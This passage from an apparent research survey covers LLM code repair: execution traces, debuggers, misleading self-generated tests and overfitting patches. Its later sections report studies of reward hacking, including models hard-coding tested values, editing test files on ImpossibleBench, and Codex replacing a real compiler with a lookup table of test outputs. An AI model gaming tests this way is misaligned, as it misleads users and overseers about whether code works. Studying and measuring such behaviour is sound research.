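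Defects4J has been public since 2014, so a model may have memorized some of the fixes. Wu and colleagues therefore collected 21 Java bugs from after GPT-3.5's training cutoff. GPT-3.5 fixed four of these on its own, eight with ChatRepair (a loop that returns test feedback) and ten with TraceRepair. With a fixed trace in the style of Haque and colleagues, it fixed one. The sample is too small to show that TraceRepair outperforms ChatRepair, and Wu and colleagues had to adapt the other methods themselves. They didn't test DeepSeek-V3.2 on these bugs, so memorization could account for part of its total of 392.

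### A controller that selects the evidence

TraceGate uses a small learning program, rather than the repair model, to choose what the model sees. When a test fails, TraceGate saves a snapshot of the failure, including the exception, the code around the crash and the values of local variables. Before each repair attempt, the learning program decides how much of the snapshot to show the model and whether to raise the token budget. TraceGate can wrap around existing repair loops, including TraceCoder.

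Both decisions use a contextual bandit. The bandit in REx chose among programs by their record of tests passed and failed refinements. A contextual bandit first looks at a description of the situation, here a list of numbers x_t that summarises the latest failure o, the snapshot s, the remaining budget B and the history of attempts H:

x_t = φ(o, s, B, H)

One policy then picks the evidence and the other picks the budget:

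a_E = π_E(x_t), a_B = π_B(x_t)

The evidence can be the failing code alone, that code with its local variables, the whole file, or a short or full version of the snapshot. The controller can also call a helper to gather more context, or show no extra evidence. It can keep the budget at its current level or raise it, but not lower it. After the attempt, TraceGate computes a reward that rises with success and progress and falls with tokens, time and repeated failures. The linear policies estimate each action's reward from a weighted sum of the numbers in x_t and adjust the weights after every attempt. They learn only from the action taken, so they get no feedback on whether showing something else would have worked better.

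Schuler and colleagues tested TraceGate with Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. They gave each of five repair loops two attempts at every task, then ran TraceGate on the failures. It solved 20.5% of them on average. With the 35B model, TraceGate raised the share of all tasks solved from 79.3% to 86.7% for the best loop, INTERVENOR, in which the model alternates between teacher and learner roles.

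But TraceGate had additional attempts at these tasks, and Schuler and colleagues did not rerun the ordinary loop on the same failures. A separate check suggests that the extra attempts matter a lot. When they reran one configuration without TraceGate on a smaller set of tasks, it solved 81.8% on average, and 5.7% of cases went from unsolved to solved between runs. If the 5.7% is a share of all the tasks, a plain rerun would have solved about 31% of the failures (5.7 out of 18.2). TraceGate solved between 28% and 36% with INTERVENOR.

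A better test of the controller is to compare it with a loop that always shows the full snapshot. On 203 tasks, the fixed version solved 163, while the adaptive version solved an average of 169 over five runs, which ranged from 81.8% to 87.0%. With two other models, the results on INTERVENOR's failures were nearly equal. TraceGate solved 27.9% of them with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 26% for the fixed version, and 20.6% with GLM-4.7-Flash, compared with 21.3%. The difference in token use was clearer, with the fixed versions using 15% to 22% more.

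The choice of evidence may not matter much for the easier tasks. Of the 149 tasks that the adaptive version solved in all five runs, only three began with the same kind of evidence every time. The controller's choices also varied with model size. With the 4B and 9B models, successful attempts used the helper more often than attempts overall did. With the 35B model, successful attempts used the helper less often and the full snapshot more often. These are only correlations, since the controller may have called the helper on harder tasks.

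### Debuggers that a model can control

Unlike print statements, a debugger lets the model choose what to look at next while the program is paused. *ChatDBG* (2024) describes an assistant that gives a model this control inside the standard debuggers GDB, LLDB and Python's Pdb. A programmer can ask why a variable is null, and the model runs debugger commands to find out. ChatDBG mainly answers a person's questions, whereas in a repair loop the model has to decide which questions to ask.

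*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built such a loop for Python. One agent can set a breakpoint, continue or restart the program, and run any Python code while the program is paused. When this agent finds a cause, it sends a repair plan to a second agent, which writes and tests the patch.

The first agent can also try a fix before anyone edits the program. In `sum_even`, for example, it could pause at line 4, run the rest of the loop with the condition reversed, and see whether the total came to 6. If the agent suspects a step is missing, it can change a variable at the breakpoint and continue the program to see whether the later error disappears. An ordinary repair loop would need a complete new version of the program to test either idea.

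InspectCoder's repair rate was between 5.1% and 60.4% higher than the best competing method's on two sets of faulty programs, drawn from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The models were Qwen2.5-Max, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These are relative gains, so the 60.4% gain may represent few extra repaired programs if the competing rate was low. The gains also reflect the combined effect of the debugger, a second agent and several rounds of reasoning.

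Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that models have had little training data on using debuggers, and put worked examples of two debugging strategies in the prompt. A weak model may need more help than that. GPT-3.5 fixed three of the 21 recent Java bugs with Wu and colleagues' adapted version of InspectCoder, and four without any tools.

### Debugger access in whole repositories

TraceCoder, TraceRepair and TraceGate all leave large multi-file projects to future work. Yuan, Moss and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested debugger access on such projects in *debug-gym*. They gave agents 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite and the tests a fix had to pass. All the agents could browse files, edit them and run the tests. One version could also use Pdb from the start, and another could use it only after five edits. Each agent had up to 50 steps and ten edits. The table shows the percentage of issues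 solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| o1-preview | 10.7 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| o3-mini | 8.5 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 11.2 points when it had the debugger from the start and 14.9 when it got the debugger after five edits. GPT-4o did slightly worse with early access but better with late access. The delay let the agents fix the easier problems first, without being distracted by another tool.

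Some of these gains may have little to do with run-time values. The debugger agents were instructed to gather information before proposing a fix, while the others were just asked for a patch. Debugger commands also didn't count towards the limit of ten edits. An agent without the debugger could still add print statements, but each change used up an edit. Without the debugger, most of the models spent their steps mainly on edits. In this setting, o1-preview and o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4o, which is surprising for reasoning models. They may have used up their edits before they understood the problem.

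The debugger made no clear difference on Aider, a set of 133 short programming exercises. GPT-4o fell from 76.4% to 69.7% with early access, and o3-mini scored 95.2% both ways. On these exercises, the agents seemed to issue debugger commands without a clear strategy. Yuan and colleagues counted which commands the agents used but not how often a session found the fault. Overall, they judged that the agents were still far from using the tools meaningfully.

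Some debugging sessions went well. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was debugging a tool that replaced lines in a file but mishandled line numbers outside the valid range. It set a breakpoint, printed the relevant variables, removed the breakpoint and fixed the bug with a single edit. In another, a shopping-cart total of 10.225 should have rounded to 10.23. Claude identified rounding as a possible cause, checked what Python returned for that number, and switched to a different rounding method. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 never passed the shopping-cart test.

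None of these experiments shows whether a coding agent of late 2026 would benefit from being given a trace. Such an agent can run the code and add print statements itself, and the newest model in the debug-gym experiment was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. TraceRepair's 23 extra fixes with DeepSeek-V3.2 are more recent evidence that run-time values help, but its repair agents worked on one method with the faulty line marked and could not collect more values. GPT-5.4's low score on questions about real test runs, which it had to answer without running anything, suggests that strong models still lack many of these facts, but it doesn't show that they would fail to collect them when they can run the code. Researchers could give the same agent free use of a terminal, add a recorded trace to the first prompt in half of the runs, and compare the repairs when both groups use the same number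 of tokens.

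## Feedback from incorrect tests

Systems such as TraceRepair and debug-gym start from a failing test that comes with the benchmark. Outside benchmarks, a model often has to write the tests itself and may get an expected output wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked a coding agent for more tests of a function that normalises years. The agent misunderstood the function's rule, so one new test expected 1961 where the function returned 1936. A repair loop would have sent that failure back to the model as evidence of a bug in the function.

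### How a wrong expected value misleads a repair

Suppose `sum_even` is correct this time, with `if x % 2 == 0:` on line 4, but the model has written this test for it:

```
assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 4
```

The expected output should be 6. When it wrote the test, the model may have read "even elements" as the elements at even positions and added 1 and 3. If the loop returns only a verdict, the feedback is false but doesn't favour any particular edit, and a model that rereads the task may find nothing to fix and return the same program. With failure detail, the model receives:

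```
With the above function, sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6. The assertion is
"assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 4". So the code does not pass the
assertion. Please fix it.
```

The model now knows what output to produce. Changing `== 0` to `== 1` makes the function return 4, so the loop stops and returns a function that adds the odd numbers.

The input and actual output are correct because they come from a real run, but the model wrote the expected output, which can be wrong. As long as `sum_even` stays correct, it will keep failing this test, and each repair round gives the model another chance to break the function.

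### Four models with both kinds of test

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Each model wrote a program and, separately, ten tests based on the task description. If the program failed any of these tests, the model received feedback and could revise the program, for up to two rounds. The benchmark's own tests then graded the final program.

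The feedback was a verdict, failure detail, or a recorded trace in LDB's block format. The researchers also ran the verdict and failure-detail loops with oracle tests. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved after two rounds. (HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more tests.)

| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 87.8 | 89.0 | 73.8 | 81.7 |
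| Oracle tests, verdict | 90.2 | 92.7 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| Oracle tests, failure detail | 92.1 | 94.5 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| Self-generated tests, verdict | 86.6 | 86.6 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Self-generated tests, failure detail | 85.4 | 79.3 | 67.1 | 75.6 |
| Self-generated tests, trace | 88.4 | 87.2 | 74.4 | 82.3 |

Details of test failures led to better results than a pass/fail verdict for all four models with oracle tests, but to worse results with self-generated tests. Both kinds of feedback from self-generated tests left every model with a lower score than it had without repair. Claude lost the most, ending with 16 fewer correct programs out of 164 than before repair.

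The pattern on MBPP+ was similar but weaker. With oracle tests, Claude's score rose from 77.0% to 83.3% when it received the verdict and to 86.0% when it received failure detail. With its own tests, its score fell to 76.2% and 75.4%, respectively. GPT-4o was an exception. With its own tests, its score rose one point when it received the verdict and did not change when it received failure detail.

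Some of the gain with oracle tests may come from programs fitted to those tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that Claude's score on the original MBPP tests fell from 92.6% to 91.8% after one round of detailed failure feedback. The score could fall only if the loop revised programs that had already passed those tests, so the feedback probably came from the extended tests, which were also used to grade the programs.

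On the HumanEval problem `can_arrange`, GPT-4o replaced a correct program with an incorrect one because its own test was wrong. The function should return the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it. The original program searched from the end of the list, but the test expected 1 for [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] instead of 4. Given the details of the failure, GPT-4o reinterpreted the task as returning the first such index and reversed the search. The new program still gave the right answers for both examples in the task description, because neither list has more than one such index.

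### How often the tests were wrong

Chen, Tao and colleagues checked the self-generated tests by running the benchmarks' reference solutions on the same inputs. The table shows the percentage of expected outputs that were correct and the percentage of test suites in which every expected output was correct.

| Model | HumanEval, outputs | HumanEval, suites | MBPP, outputs | MBPP, suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
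| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 59.1 | 85.6 | 58.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1 | 56.7 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 49.4 | 82.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84.8 | 44.5 | 77.3 | 44.4 |

One wrong expected output is enough to fail a correct program, so suites are much less reliable than single tests. If GPT-4o's errors on HumanEval had been independent, only 0.898¹⁰, or 34%, of its suites would have been entirely correct. The actual figure was 59%, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems, presumably ones that GPT-4o had misunderstood or found hard to calculate. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem, the share of entirely correct HumanEval suites fell to 48%, and its HumanEval+ score after one round of failure detail fell from 84.1% to 83.5%.

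How often a failing verdict is false also depends on how good the programs are. Let p be the share of first programs that are correct, a the chance that a correct program fails the self-generated tests, and b the chance that an incorrect one does. The share of failing verdicts that are false is:

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

On HumanEval, 88% of GPT-4o's programs were correct. Its tests failed 38% of the correct programs and 80% of the incorrect ones, so 77% of the failing verdicts were about correct programs. On LiveCodeBench problems of medium difficulty, its tests failed 85% of the correct programs, but only 33% of its programs were correct, so 30% of the failing verdicts were false. (According to the paper's text, false verdicts outnumber true ones on medium and hard problems, but its figures show the reverse.) As a model gets better at writing programs, its tests therefore need to improve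 too, or a larger share of its failing verdicts will be false.

### LiveCodeBench and its exceptions

The formula suggests that self-generated tests should do the most harm on easy problems and may help on harder ones. This is broadly consistent with the LiveCodeBench results, which cover 450 problems published between September 2023 and September 2024. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after two rounds with self-generated tests.

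| Model and difficulty | No repair | Verdict | Failure detail | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, easy | 89.3 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 91.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, easy | 93.1 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, easy | 72.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, easy | 74.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o, medium | 33.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 34.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, medium | 48.0 | 49.7 | 43.3 | 48.6 |
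| Llama 3 70B, medium | 10.3 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, medium | 23.4 | 23.4 | 21.1 | 24.0 |

On the medium problems, the verdict helped three models and made no difference for Qwen2.5-Coder. Failure detail still did worse than the verdict in seven of the eight rows. Even when a program is wrong, an incorrect expected output can lead the model to make the wrong fix.

On the hard problems, failure detail raised GPT-4o's score from 6.0% to 8.6%, a gain of about three problems, and lowered Claude's from 16.4% to 8.6%. Across all difficulties, GPT-4o was the only model that improved with either the verdict (46.0% to 49.1%) or failure detail (46.0% to 48.0%). All four models improved with the trace, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

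The researchers conclude that traces consistently outperform the other feedback. This is true of their averages over the three benchmarks, but GPT-4o solved more LiveCodeBench problems with the verdict than with the trace.

### A trace without the expected output

These results don't show how much a trace helps when added to details of the test failure, because the model was given the trace instead of those details. The trace included the input, the variables' values before and after each block, and the return value, but not the expected output or whether the test had passed. The model was told to explain each block, judge it against the task description, and repeat the program if the program was correct. On `can_arrange`, GPT-4o judged all three blocks correct and kept its program.

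The trace's advantage could therefore come from leaving the expected output out of the prompt. On HumanEval+, a model that always kept its first program would match the "no repair" row, which is higher than the failure-detail row for every model. Compared with no repair, the trace improved scores by at most 0.6 points after two rounds, and Claude's score fell by 1.8. The largest gain on either basic benchmark was GPT-4o's on MBPP+, from 76.5% to 79.1%, still below the 83.1% it reached with failure detail from oracle tests. A condition that gave only the input and the actual output, with the same request to check each block, would have separated the effect of the trace from that of hiding the expected output.

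### Working without supplied tests

A system could avoid relying on unreliable self-generated tests by using no test results at all. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) introduces DryRUN, a system that never runs the program. The model writes a plan, revises it twice and turns it into code. It then goes through two rounds of generating an input, simulating the run line by line, revising the plan and rewriting the code, followed by a final revision.

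Silva and Perera tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both with minimal reasoning, on 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025. They compared DryRUN, which received the problem descriptions without their examples, with CodeSIM, which runs programs on those examples and has the model predict the execution trace when a program fails. With GPT-5 mini, DryRUN solved 67.5% of the problems and CodeSIM solved 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM solved 74.6%. The standard deviations over three runs were between 1.9 and 7.5 points, so neither result shows which system is better. DryRUN used about 30% fewer tokens.

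The imagined traces contributed little. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on the 37 hard problems as Silva and Perera added each stage.

| Stages used | Solved |
|---|---|
| Code written directly | 27.9 |
| Plan first | 43.2 |
| Plan revised twice | 48.6 |
| Two imagined runs added | 49.5 |
| Final revision added | 53.2 |

The two imagined runs added one success in 111 attempts. CodeSIM solved 41.4% of the same problems, fewer than DryRUN solved with planning alone. The models were set to reason as little as possible, so much of the benefit of planning may come from restoring reasoning that the settings had switched off.

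With DryRUN, the model chose inputs that it could trace. On one problem, CodeSIM's failing example contained nine-digit numbers, and the model listed the steps, skipped the arithmetic and concluded that the code was wrong because the prompt had already reported a failure. For the same problem, DryRUN's model picked a list of four small primes and traced it to the end. Smaller models may be unable to follow DryRUN's routine. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 6 of the 18 easy problems with DryRUN and 13 with CodeSIM.

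DryRUN avoids false results from incorrect tests, but it also has no outside evidence. If the model has misread the task, its imagined run of the code can confirm the mistake.

### Getting a model to doubt its tests

When Chen, Tao and colleagues gave the model the verdict and failure detail, they also told it to repeat its program if the program had no bug. Claude still lost 16 HumanEval+ problems, so allowing it to disagree with the feedback was not enough to prevent losses.

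In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) describe UTDebug, a system in which the model predicts the expected output for each test input eight times. UTDebug keeps the most common answer and discards the test if too few predictions agree. It then uses one failing test as feedback, but accepts the revised program only if it passes more of the whole test set than the previous version did.

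In the `sum_even` example, the vote would probably replace the 4 with a 6 if the error was a slip. If the error came from a consistent misreading, the vote would keep the 4, but checking the edit would help. If four of the five tests are right, the correct program passes those four. The reversed program passes the faulty test but fails most of the others, so UTDebug would discard the edit.

The researchers also trained models to write tests that expose faults and have correct outputs. These goals conflict, because the inputs most likely to break a program are often edge cases whose outputs are hard to predict. On 170 programs with subtle faults, Qwen2.5 7B scored 12.9 points higher when debugging with tests from a trained model than without tests, and 5.3 points higher than with tests from an untrained model.

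*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown buggy code while writing tests wrote more incorrect tests, and fewer that exposed the bug, than when shown the fixed version. Writing tests from the description alone avoids this problem, but Prasad and colleagues found that such tests were poor at revealing errors.

*VIBEPASS* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with self-generated tests at least as useful for repair as external ones across 12 frontier models and 173 tasks. However, the benchmark is about exposing and repairing hidden bugs. When every program has a bug, p is zero in the formula above and no failing verdict can be false, so the main danger in the HumanEval+ results is absent.

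Tests remain a weak point for the coding agents of late 2026. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests for changes to real projects. The agents tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error. When asked to judge finished code, the agents were right 53% of the time. With feedback from correct outside tests, they repaired a tenth to a third of their missed errors when told only that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when told which test had failed.

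*FeatureArc* (2026) pooled results from several agents working on features in stages and found that the agents' own test results were a weak predictor of hidden test results. Code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's last run of its own tests passed, and 45.2% of the time when that run failed.

A strong model can sometimes recognise a faulty test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 was responsible for a puzzle app's answer checker, and one test expected 1 where the specification gave 2. Opus pointed out the contradiction, kept the correct code and proposed changing the assertion. However, the specification contained the answer for that exact input. Without such an example, the model would have to work out the expected output itself and could repeat the mistake that produced the faulty test.

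## Repairs that special-case the tested inputs

Even when a test is correct, a program can pass it without doing the task. The visible test for `sum_even` expects 6 for [1, 2, 3, 4], and this version passes:

```
def sum_even(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 6
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    return total
```

The function still adds the odd numbers in all other lists. For [2, 2, 5], it returns 5 instead of 4. This is special-casing, which means making a program return the expected output for the tested inputs without implementing the required behaviour.

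### Telling special-casing from an incomplete repair

A hard-coded answer, like the 6 above, is the simplest form of special-casing. A model can also write too narrow a condition, for example by changing line 4 of the original function to `if x == 2 or x == 4:`. That version adds the right numbers in the tested list but ignores all other even numbers, such as 6 and 8.

A repair can pass the test and fail on other inputs without special-casing anything, when the model fixes one fault but misses another. Suppose the faulty function had also looped over `set(numbers)`, which drops repeated values. Correcting the reversed condition would make the test pass, but the function would wrongly return 2 for [2, 2, 5].

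| Program | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [2, 2, 5] | [6, 7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Hard-coded answer | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Condition fitted to 2 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Honest repair that drops repeats | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Each of the two extra inputs misses one of the faulty programs. Researchers often use "overfitting" for any program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones, so an overfitting rate counts both special-casing and ordinary mistakes. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, warn that this pattern alone does not show that a model cheated.

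Reading the code helps detect special-casing, but a branch that contains a tested value may be legitimate. In the domino problem from the Self-Debugging prompts, the visible test expects 3 for a board of length 2. A correct program can compute the number of coverings as f(n) = 4f(n − 2) − f(n − 4) for even n, starting from f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 3. Such a program would contain a line that returns 3 when n is 2.

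Sometimes the model's reasoning is the only evidence of why it added a condition. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a PHP date library, whose code kept producing "6 weeks 3 days". The agent noticed that the tests set the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, and added a check for whether the factors differed from the defaults. Without the agent's reasoning, a reviewer might take that check for an ordinary design decision.

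### What each kind of feedback lets a model copy

To hard-code an answer, a model needs the expected output and a way for the program to recognise the tested input. Detailed failure feedback supplies both, as does a Python traceback that quotes a one-line `assert`. A message such as `4 != 6` leaves out the input, but the model could still write `if total == 4: return 6` just before the function returns. This patch passes the test but returns 6 for [1, 3], where the correct answer is 0.

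A pass/fail verdict doesn't include a test's input or expected output, although the MBPP and TransCoder prompts give both in the task description. Hiding the tests can't prevent every kind of overfitting, because a genuine attempt at a fix can be incomplete and still pass tests the model has never seen.

A recorded trace gives the model more places to hard-code the expected output. For example, the trace of `sum_even` shows that x is 4 on the last pass through the loop, so a model could add `if x == 4: total = 6`. But the model still has to get the 6 from the test, unless the system also supplies correct values, as TraceFixer does.

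A trace might reduce special-casing by making the real fault easier to find, or it might encourage a model to patch individual values. The comparisons of traces with error messages don't settle this, because they measured how many programs passed without examining how the programs passed.

### Overfitting before language models

Automated repair had this problem before language models wrote patches. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tested two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on faulty student solutions to six small C assignments. GenProg made random edits by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, then kept and recombined the versions that passed more tests. TrpAutoRepair tried single random edits.

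Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of the second automatically to cover every branch of a correct solution. The tools used the instructor's tests to repair 778 faulty programs, and the researchers checked the results with the second set.

GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given for 59.9% of the programs, and TrpAutoRepair did so for 57.1%. The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches generated using fewer tests did worse on the held-out tests. Programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair were more likely to lose working behaviour than to gain it.

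One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using the generated tests as its guide this time, GenProg produced a patch with these lines:

```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the six generated tests, (2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median happens to be the third number. For (6, 2, 8), the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The student's version passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

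GenProg could only reuse code already in the program, so it usually could not hard-code a new answer. It still overfitted by using conditions that happened to make the tests pass. A language model can overfit in the same way, and it can also hard-code any value it has seen.

The students' final programs also overfitted, often failing held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the students' fixes and the tools' patches. An automatic grader told the students how many tests had run and how many had passed but didn't show them the tests, so they couldn't have copied the expected outputs. Most of their failures were therefore presumably ordinary mistakes.

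After overfitting was found in tools that make random edits, Le, Thung and colleagues also found it in semantics-based repair, which derives constraints from a program's behaviour and searches for code that satisfies them.

### Refining patches on SWE-bench

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured overfitting by language models on 449 GitHub issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each wrote a patch for every issue and, separately, a test based on the issue's description. If the patch failed the test, the model could change either one in a repair loop of up to 15 rounds. The researchers counted a patch as overfitting if it passed the generated test but failed the benchmark's hidden tests or broke existing behaviour.

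| Model and stage | Passed the generated test | Of these, overfitting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before the loop | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the loop | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, before the loop | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, after the loop | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

With Claude, the loop made 22 more patches pass the generated test, but 14 of them overfit. That rate is much higher than among the initial patches, though the loop itself may not have caused the difference. It ran only when the first patch failed the test, and those cases probably involved harder issues or worse tests. The other eight patches were good, but the net gain was only five, because one of the eight issues was already solved before the loop and the loop broke two other correct patches.

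These rates don't show how often the models special-cased a test. In one example, the patch was meant to make Django, a web framework, display stored JSON values as valid JSON. The refined patch converted any suitable value correctly, but it showed a blank placeholder for data that couldn't be converted, where the hidden test required the data as text. The repair was incomplete, but it did not hard-code an answer. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong, and the researchers did not separate faults in the tests from faults in the patches.

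They also ran the loop without showing the model the generated test, so it was told only whether the patch had passed. In another version, they removed the other hints from the prompt, such as the line suspected of causing the failure. The table covers only the patches that passed as a result of the loop.

| Model and information | Passed the generated test | Correct | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
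| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, test and hints | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, verdict and hints | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, verdict only | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, test and hints | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, verdict and hints | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 16 | 5 | 11 |

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of feedback on overfitting, because the first two conditions for each model differ only in whether the model saw the test. Hiding the test reduced the number of correct patches more than the number of overfitting ones. For Claude, the overfitting rate rose from 64% to 72%, but the standard error of that difference is about 15 points, so the experiment is too small to show whether failure details cause more overfitting than a verdict does. A better version would use tests known to be correct, start every condition from the same faulty programs, and add a condition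 with traces.

When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the benchmark's hidden tests, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the final check. Because the models had already seen the hidden tests, the check used only older tests for existing behaviour, so a patch that special-cased the hidden tests could have passed.

SWE-bench's hidden tests miss some wrong patches even in ordinary use. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis that found that overfitting patches raised reported success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

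### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the task, which avoided the need to separate cheating from honest mistakes. In one example, the task is to write `is_prime`, but the altered test requires it to reject 7. Any correct program fails this test, but a model can pass it by adding `if x == 7: return False`. The models had instructions to follow the description and stop if a test contradicted it.

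The researchers altered tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench issues. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected output. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original assertion and added another that contradicted it. The one-off version is the better measure of special-casing, because a simple branch on the input can't return two different answers for the same call.

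GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench figure includes other ways of defeating the tests, because the models could edit the test files. On those tasks, the OpenAI models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests. The LiveCodeBench figure is a cleaner measure of special-casing, because the models could submit only code.

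GPT-4.1 special-cased a test in its repair to Sphinx, a documentation tool. Its code checked for the exact attribute name used in the test, `other_method`, and substituted a class whose method returned the expected string, `"different_string"`.

Hiding the tests reduced success on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance and stopped the models from changing the tests, but not from special-casing the tested inputs. Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. On average across all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. The figures for the conflicting tasks again combine all the ways of defeating a test.

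These rates overstate the risk in an ordinary repair loop, where the test is correct and a genuine fix can pass it. They are more relevant to loops where the model writes its own tests, because a wrong expected output creates the same conflict as a one-off alteration.

Anthropic has run a similar test on newer models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These figures include every kind of cheating. Anthropic has since released other models, including Opus 5.5. Such figures can also change after publication, as when Anthropic (2025) corrected its results for an impossible-task test several months after releasing Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

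### How often models hard-code tested values

Khalifa and colleagues came closer to measuring special-casing on ordinary tasks. They showed models up to three tests for each HumanEval problem, then used GPT-5 nano to check every passing solution and flag those that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to satisfy them. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

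It flagged 3% of passing solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4% from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The researchers then trained the models on number puzzles that they could also "solve" by editing the test or the question, and rewarded them whenever the test passed. About 1.2% of the examples in the first stage of training contained cheating. After training, the flagged shares on HumanEval rose to 38% and 41%. The puzzle training had not involved copying test values, so training on one way to defeat a test had made the models more likely to use another.

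Larger programs offer more opportunities for special-casing. In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave coding agents 30 projects to build, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6. They could run visible tests of individual features and revise their code, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together.

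In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up each input in that table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

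Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. Most of the difference between visible and hidden scores seems to come from incomplete work rather than special-casing, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking".

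More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings it grew. Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the SQL task from 35 to 9 percentage points but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Richer feedback may help an agent that has overlooked an interaction between features, but not one that can't write the code to handle it.

### Repair scores when every test was visible

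In many repair studies, a program that special-cased the tested inputs would have counted as a success. The table compares the information available to the model with what was used to evaluate the final program.

| Study and benchmark | Visible during repair | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Debugging and LDB, TransCoder | All ten tests | The same tests |
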